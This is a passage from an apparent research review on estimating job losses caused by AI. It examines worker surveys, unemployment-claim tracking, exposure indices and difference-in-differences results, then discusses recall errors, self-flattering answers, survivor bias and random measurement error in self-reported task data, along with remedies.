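Dixon, a sociologist, asked, "Since 2023, have you lost a job due to AI", giving as an example a previous job whose tasks had been automated. About 3% said yes, 95% said no, and the rest were unsure. About 6% said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% reported an AI-related promotion.

Everyone in Dixon's sample had a job at the time, so the survey missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. This makes 3% too low as an estimate for the whole workforce. The unemployment rate was 4.1%, so even if every unemployed person had lost their job to AI, the share would rise only to about 7% (4.1% plus 3% of the other 95.9%), not counting people who had stopped looking for work. The real correction is probably much smaller.

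Other errors could make the figure too high. Three percent of 1,250 is about 38 people, so a dozen careless answers would matter. Workers may also blame AI for a loss that had another cause, or fail to blame it when they should. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes a freelance writer in New Jersey who lost a job writing letters to government officials and suspects, but may not know, that AI played a part.

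A Gallup survey from early 2026 covers some of the people Dixon missed. It asked people who were unemployed because of a layoff to give the main reason for the layoff in their own words, and only 1% named AI or automation (James and Pendell, 2026, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*). Many named restructuring or cost-cutting, and AI could have led to either without the worker knowing. People are also less likely to mention AI when a question is open-ended than when it names AI.

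Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) surveyed 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 in almost the same week as Dixon and found that 27% believed they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. This is compatible with Dixon's 3%, because the Axios question also covers acquaintances. If 3% of people have lost a job to AI and each respondent has ten acquaintances in mind, the chance that at least one of the 11 has lost a job this way is 1 − 0.97^11, or about 28%.

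Unemployment insurance claims are official records, so they don't depend on workers' memories. California now tracks these claims by how exposed people's occupations are to AI. According to UCLA's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026), claims up to May 2026 showed no statewide surge in layoffs from highly exposed jobs.

TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker finds no statewide layoff surge* reports that the researchers also checked six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs. Claims rose after the planned layoff dates, and an estimated 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. So the tracker can detect large layoffs, but the only evidence that AI caused these ones is the employers' own statements. Studies of layoffs in the computer and robot era had the same difficulty establishing the cause.

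### What workers think AI could do

Gmyrek and colleagues asked Polish workers to rate tasks by "how much you think artificial intelligence can automate" them. Each person rated 35 tasks drawn at random from one of nine broad occupational groups. The survey produced 52,558 usable ratings of 2,861 tasks.

Few respondents were in a good position to judge. In 91.5% of cases, they did not do the task they were rating or a similar one. A hotel manager, for example, could be rating the work of a mine manager. Half of respondents had never used generative AI. People who knew the task or frequently used AI gave higher ratings.

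A group of labor market experts then reviewed 608 of the tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, workers had given welding an average score of 0.43, and the experts cut it to 0.05 because a chatbot can't weld. The workers may have been thinking of robots, since the question mentioned artificial intelligence in general. An introduction had explained the difference, however. The experts raised the score for estimating a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64.

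Gmyrek and colleagues used two AI models to settle such differences and to extend the scores to other tasks. The final index therefore combines the opinions of workers and experts with the output of AI models, so it isn't independent evidence of what workers know about their own jobs. Clerical jobs were the most exposed.

### Fear of job loss and actual layoffs

Workers surveyed by Hartley and colleagues put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. The average was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. These averages don't describe a typical worker, because 53% of non-users put their risk below 5%, and a minority with much higher answers pulled the average up. Hartley and colleagues asked non-users this question only in the last wave, in March 2026, so the survey can't show whether non-users' fears have grown.

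Hartley and colleagues write that this 20% slightly exceeds the share of workers who lose a job for any reason over two years. The comparison is doubtful because they also cite a one-year rate of 16%. If every worker faced that same risk each year, about 29% would lose a job at least once in two years.

People who used AI more also saw a greater risk to themselves. Ten extra hours of use a week was associated with a risk estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even among similar people in the same broad occupational group. Hartley and colleagues think workers learn from using AI that it could replace them, but people who already feel threatened may also make more effort to learn it.

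To see whether exposed workers were losing their jobs, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design. It compares the change in an outcome after ChatGPT's release in more exposed occupations with the change in less exposed ones. For example, if monthly moves into unemployment rose from 1.0% to 1.3% in exposed occupations and from 1.0% to 1.2% in others, the estimated effect would be 0.1 points. The full version uses every level of exposure across 85 occupational groups:

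outcome = occupation effect + month effect + β × exposure × after + error

"After" is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before, and β is the effect of exposure. The design assumes that without ChatGPT, outcomes in all these occupations would have changed in the same way. The researchers then used their survey to convert exposure into predicted AI use.

| Outcome | Estimate for 10 points more predicted AI use | Largest harm the data allow |
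|---|---|---|
| Job postings, to February 2025 | 2.7% fewer | About 8% fewer |
| Monthly moves from work into unemployment, to November 2025 | 0.14 points more | About 0.37 points more |

Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The results rule out a collapse of exposed occupations, but not substantial harm. About 1.1% of workers normally become unemployed each month, so an extra 0.37 percentage points would be an increase of a third. Over two years, that would mean nearly 9 more moves into unemployment per 100 workers. The design also can't detect job losses that affect all occupations equally.

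The researchers did find harm in one test, which used Anthropic's exposure score instead. Job postings fell by a statistically significant 11% for every 10 points of predicted AI use. They discount this result because the score relies largely on observed AI use, which may be highest where firms were already cutting costs. The problems with classifying chats are another reason for caution.

The employment data also can't test workers' fears fully, because they end in November 2025 and someone who answered in March 2026 was forecasting up to March 2028. The data show that mass layoffs had not begun in exposed occupations by November 2025, but not whether the workers' forecasts were wrong.

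## Errors in self-reported task data and their effect on results

Inaccurate answers about tasks can hide a real link between routine work and job loss, or make one appear where none exists. Some errors are random, such as memory slips that make one clerk's answer too high and another's too low. Others shift many answers in the same direction. The table gives the likely effect of each type of error on a test of whether workers in routine jobs do worse than others.

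| Error | Where it is most likely | Likely effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor recall and vague answer choices | German surveys, PIAAC | Link looks too weak |
| Different standards for the same answer | Comparisons between countries or language groups | Could go either way |
| Inflated descriptions of one's own work | Questions about abilities, problem-solving and autonomy | Work looks less routine; the link could go either way |
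| Dislike of the job | Questions about repetition and monotony | Link looks too strong |
| No answers from people who lost their jobs | Surveys of current workers | Harm looks too small |
| Tasks measured after the technology arrived | Surveys from the middle or end of a change | Link looks too weak, or reverses |

### Memory, vague scales and different standards

Most task surveys ask people to sum up months of work in a word or two. The 2005/06 German survey, for example, offered "frequently", "sometimes" and "never", so two technicians who both test equipment twice a week could easily choose different answers. PIAAC's choices, from never to daily, are clearer, but workers still answer from memory. They may remember one hard problem better than forty ordinary emails, which would make their work look less routine than it is.

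Groups of workers can also differ in what they count as repetitive or complex. In the Princeton survey, people who took the interview in Spanish reported much more routine work than others in the same occupation. Employers may have given them more repetitive work, or the Spanish wording may have led them to describe similar work as more repetitive.

If workers in poorer countries call simpler problems "complex", PIAAC data understate how much more routine their work is than work in richer countries. In *Establishment size and the task content of jobs*, De Vera and Garcia-Brazales (2024) measure each answer against the average for the worker's own country. This removes national differences in how people answer, but it also removes any real differences between countries, so it helps only with comparisons within each country.

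In *What do workers do?*, Tijdens and Visintin (2016) compared workers' tasks across 13 countries using an online survey run by WageIndicator, a group of national websites where people check salaries. Respondents chose their occupation, saw a list of its tasks (usually seven to ten) and marked how often they did each one, from never to daily. Between November 2013 and August 2015, 33,678 people answered these questions. For two thirds of the tasks, the most common answer ranged from "never" in one country to "daily" in another.

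Tijdens and Visintin see this range as a sign of substantial differences between countries, but most of the samples are too small to show that. Across 427 occupations and 13 countries, there are on average about six respondents per occupation in each country, and Australia had only 116 in total. Suppose that in every country 60% of workers did a task daily and 10% gave each of the other four answers. With one respondent per country, the chance that at least one of the 13 says "never" is 1 − 0.9^13, or about 75%, and at least one will almost certainly say "daily". Identical countries could therefore produce a range this wide. The respondents were also volunteers, and only 1 to 5% of the websites' visitors complete the survey, so the countries may differ in who chose to answer.

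### Making a job sound better or worse

People may exaggerate what their work involves, even when they have little to gain. In *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis*, Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues (2004) tested this with 431 office clerks at a large US public organization. They randomly gave some clerks a list of tasks, such as maintaining appointment calendars, and gave the others the same list with "ability to" in front of each item. The clerks marked which items were part of their job.

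The list covered 12 areas of the job, with 4 to 13 items in each. Clerks who saw the "ability to" version accepted an average of 0.8 more items per area. The researchers also planted 14 false items, such as checking documents against a style standard that the organization didn't use. Clerks accepted an average of 1.0 of these as tasks and 2.0 as abilities.

The gap could arise without exaggeration if a job calls for an ability that its holder seldom uses. To test this, Morgeson and colleagues gave the lists, without the false items, to 48 supervisors and job analysts, who had no reason to exaggerate. Their answers to the two versions did not differ consistently. This supports the explanation that the clerks wanted to look good, but the researchers calculated that such a small group had only a 53% chance of revealing a medium-sized difference.

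Most surveys in this field ask workers about their tasks. The survey of workers from the closed car plant in Genk asked about "task competencies" instead, so its answers are more open to inflation. Overreporting can also distort scores based on the German lists of activities, because each extra analytic activity a worker ticks raises the analytic score and, in some versions, lowers the routine score.

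If everyone inflated their answers equally, the average would be too high, but the order of workers and most comparisons between them would stay the same. Morgeson and colleagues expect more inflation in complex jobs, because outsiders can't easily check what the work involves. That would exaggerate the difference between professionals and clerks. Clerks might instead inflate more than professionals, to make a modest job sound better, and the survey would then understate the difference.

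Fernández-Macías and Bisello note in *Measuring the Content and Methods of Work* that "routine" means boring to most people, so a worker who dislikes a job may call it more repetitive than a contented colleague who does the same tasks.

Unhappy workers may describe their jobs as more repetitive, and they are also more likely to quit. A researcher who asks about repetition and then records who leaves could therefore find that "routine" workers leave more often, even if no machine has affected their jobs. The study of robots in 20 European countries may have a similar problem, because people who resent or fear the robots may describe their work as duller.

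### Who answers, and when

Surveys of current workers miss the people whom technology has already put out of work. Suppose a company has 100 clerks, 60 who mostly enter data and 40 who mostly deal with customers, and software replaces 20 of the data-entry clerks. In a survey of the remaining 80, half would report mostly entering data, down from 60% before. Clerical work would seem to have become less routine, though no remaining clerk's tasks had changed.

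The Princeton analysis and the 2024 German survey both have this gap. Interviewers could ask unemployed people about their last job, but those people would describe it from memory and might blame technology for losing it.

Measuring tasks after automation has begun can reverse a result. Suppose clerks and packers both spend 60% of their time on routine tasks. Software then takes over much of the clerks' routine work, and some clerks lose their jobs. In a survey held afterwards, clerks will report less routine work than packers. Because clerks are also the group that lost jobs, routine work will seem to protect people from job loss.

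### How much random error shrinks an effect

Random error has a predictable effect on a simple comparison. Suppose researchers score how routine each worker's job is, and each score is the true routine content plus an error. Then

estimated effect = true effect × (variance of true content ÷ variance of scores)

where variance measures how widely the values are spread. The effect shrinks because very high scores tend to include errors that pushed them up, so the people who have them differ less from everyone else than their scores suggest. If 70% of the variance is real, and one more point of routine content truly lowers pay by 10%, researchers will find a drop of only 7%.

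Error makes self-reported task scores less reliable, especially when researchers compare people in the same occupation. Suppose occupation explains 40% of the variance in scores and the occupation averages contain no error. Comparing people within occupations then removes that 40% but none of the error, so error makes up a larger share of the remaining variance.

| | All workers | Between occupations | Within occupations |
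|---|---|---|---|
| Real variance | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Error | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Share that is real | 70% | 100% | 50% |

The share for people in the same occupation is (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, so the 10% effect looks like 5%. A researcher might attribute the fall in the estimate from 7% to 5% to occupation, when random error caused all of it.

In the Princeton survey, workers whose routine scores were one standard deviation higher earned about 10% less overall, but only 3% less than others in the same occupation. Given the shares above, random error alone would have reduced the earnings gap from 10% to about 7%. Random error therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop to 3%, though the 3% estimate is imprecise.

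The 70% figure is an illustration, but it has some support. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability*, by Dierdorff and Wilson, combined the results of 46 studies. When people rated the same job twice, on average six and a half weeks apart, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.69. For questions about how often people do a task, the average was 0.72. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, this correlation equals the share of variance in the ratings that is not due to error.

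However, these correlations measure whether each person ranked their tasks in the same order both times, for instance with phone calls above annual reports. Ranking one's own tasks consistently is easier than placing a worker correctly relative to colleagues, so the 70% figure may be too high for comparisons between workers.

The calculation also assumes that:

- Occupation averages are free of error.
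- The errors are unrelated to workers' true tasks and to anything else that affects their pay.
- Routine content has the same effect within occupations as between them.
- The analysis contains no other task score with errors of its own.

The first assumption is the most doubtful. Half the occupations in the Princeton survey had eight or fewer respondents, too few for individual errors to cancel out. Dierdorff and Wilson estimate that the reliability of workers' combined ratings on a 100-task questionnaire averages 0.39 with five workers and 0.61 with 25, where 1 would mean no error. People in an occupation may also share a misunderstanding, and adding respondents would not remove that error.

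If 5 of the 40 points between occupations are error, then 35 of the 60 points within occupations are real, or 58% instead of 50%. Comparisons within occupations are therefore somewhat more reliable than the simple calculation implies, and comparisons between occupations are less reliable.

If the last assumption fails, random error can create a false effect. For example, people with repetitive jobs tend to face fewer hard problems. If a survey measures problem-solving badly, some of the effect of problem-solving on pay will appear as a penalty for routine work, even if routine work itself has no effect.

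### Are differences within an occupation noise?

Industrial psychologists traditionally thought of a job as a fixed thing, so if two people in the same job described it differently, at least one had to be mistaken. If that were always true, a worker-level measure would add only noise to an occupation average.

People disagree about how often workers in an occupation do a given task. In an earlier European project that Tijdens and Visintin describe, experts and jobholders rated how often people do each of ten tasks in 160 occupations across eight countries. Agreement was strong for only 12% of the occupations, and lacking for 51%. Jobholders' ratings didn't differ from the experts', so flattering descriptions of one's own job can't be the main reason for the disagreement. Jobs within an occupation may have varied, or the raters may have been guessing.

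*Interrater Agreement of Incumbent Job Specification Importance Ratings* covers 38,041 US federal employees in 61 occupations, who rated how important various skills and other qualities were to their jobs. Agreement was too low in nearly every occupation, most likely because a single job title covered several distinct kinds of work, in which case much of the disagreement reflected real differences between jobs.

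*Modeling Error Variance in Job Specification Ratings* gives more support to the traditional view. Raters ranked the required skills and traits differently, and their organization, level and demographic characteristics didn't explain why. But two people at the same level of the same organization can have different duties, so unexplained differences aren't necessarily errors.

Morgeson and Campion (2000) also cautioned that systematic differences in ratings may reflect real differences in the work. Lievens, Sanchez and colleagues (2010), in *Lack of Consensus among Competency Ratings of the Same Occupation*, cite a study of assistant public defenders who handled similar cases in the same district under the same boss. The defenders worked in very different ways, which were related to their earlier professional experience.

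Lievens and colleagues reasoned that if such differences are real, workers should agree more in jobs that leave little room for choice. They asked 192 workers in 64 occupations to rate how much various competencies mattered in their jobs. Agreement was higher in occupations that involve operating equipment or dealing directly with the public, and lower in complex ones. Together with a few related factors, these features explained 25% of the differences in agreement across occupations. But complex work is also harder to describe, so one would expect less agreement there even if all the differences were mistakes. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of how much of the variation in answers is real.

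Comparing workers' answers with other information is more informative than comparing raters with one another. In the Princeton survey, for example, answers were linked to pay within occupations. De Vera and Garcia-Brazales found a link to workplace size in PIAAC and the World Bank's STEP surveys. Within the same occupation, people at workplaces with at least 50 employees reported doing more non-routine analytical work than people at smaller ones, by 5 to 15% of a standard deviation. Employers' own reports, available for nine countries, showed the same pattern, which makes it less likely that employees of large organizations just describe their work in grander terms.

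Some of the variation within occupations is therefore real, and researchers who use only occupation averages miss it. How much is real remains uncertain, because workplace size explains only a little of the variation and most of the psychologists' evidence is about skills and competencies, not tasks.

### Remedies

The easiest way to reduce these errors is to ask about concrete tasks. The clerks' experiment supports this, since they accepted fewer false items in the task version. In Dierdorff and Wilson's data, raters also agreed more about specific tasks (average reliability 0.77) than about general activities such as supervising others (0.61). But part of that gap came from differences in the number of raters and questions. With five raters and 100 questions, ratings of general activities were slightly more reliable.

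Concrete questions also make occupations harder to compare. WageIndicator needed 3,237 tasks to cover 427 occupations, and a nurse's list has little in common with a welder's. Someone still has to classify each task as routine or non-routine.

Researchers can estimate and reduce random error by interviewing the same people twice. Averaging two answers with independent errors halves the error variance. In the example above, error within occupations would fall from 30 points to 15, so the real share of the variation within occupations would rise from 50% to 67% (30 ÷ 45). If the true effect were 10%, researchers would then estimate it at 6.7% instead of 5%.

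Comparing a worker's answers from two interviews can reveal only errors that change from one interview to the next. A driver who takes "repetitive" to mean "tedious" will probably do so both times. The interviews also have to be fairly close together because, as Autor and Handel note, workers can change what they do as their jobs change. If two years pass, a real change in duties will look like an error.

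Diaries reduce the need to remember because workers write down what they are doing during the day or answer a short message at random times. They also record hours directly, so researchers don't have to assume, as Bouquet and Sheffi did, that every task in an occupation takes equally long. Asking people to estimate their time from memory is a poor substitute. In Dierdorff and Wilson's data, questions about time spent had an average repeat correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.72 for questions about frequency.

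Part of the case for diaries comes from research on total working hours. In 1994 John Robinson and Ann Bostrom compared Americans' estimates of their working week with their time diaries and found that people who claimed the longest weeks overstated them most. But a one-week diary will miss most yearly tasks and many monthly ones, and people with hectic jobs may be the least willing to keep a diary.

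Anchoring vignettes address differences in standards by having everyone rate the same fictional worker as well as themselves. Suppose two people in different countries both rate the difficulty of their own problems at 4 out of 5. They then read about a clerk who corrects invoices from a checklist. The first rates the clerk's problems at 2 and the second at 4. The second person evidently has a lower threshold for "difficult" and sees their own problems as no harder than the clerk's.

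In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and coauthors studied political influence using vignettes, in which people rate fictional characters as well as themselves. People in China had reported more say in government than people in Mexico, but the order reversed after the researchers adjusted for how people rated the characters. Vignettes work only if people judge themselves and the characters by the same standard. Someone who exaggerates their own job has no reason to exaggerate a fictional clerk's, so vignettes won't correct the exaggeration.

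Researchers can also ask supervisors or employers, as in the clerks' experiment and the STEP surveys. These informants have less reason to make a worker's job sound better than it is, but may not know how the worker spends the day. Researchers can also train people to answer in the same way. Lievens and colleagues cite an experiment in which trained consultants agreed with one another more than untrained ones did, but they doubt that greater agreement is always an improvement, because training could also remove real differences.

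None of these methods adds the people who have lost their jobs to the data. To include them, researchers need to ask workers about their tasks before a technology spreads, then link the answers to payroll or social insurance records. The records show who left, when they found work again and what it paid, even if they never answer another survey. Because pay and employment then come from records and not from the workers themselves, a gloomy or boastful worker can't distort both the task data and the outcomes.

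Existing studies have had only parts of this design. Blien and colleagues had official records of laid-off Germans, but only one routine score for each occupation. The American payroll study of AI has monthly employment records but no task answers from the workers. The 2024 German survey could supply both kinds of data for a study of generative AI if its respondents agreed to have their answers linked to their employment records.

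Linking workers' task answers to payroll or national records would create other problems. People who refuse permission may differ from those who agree, and a payroll company loses track of anyone who moves to an employer it doesn't serve. National records are more complete, but a gap in them could still mean unemployment, early retirement, self-employment or a move abroad. Linking also wouldn't correct mistakes in the original task answers. To estimate those mistakes, researchers would need to ask at least some workers the task questions twice before the technology arrived.
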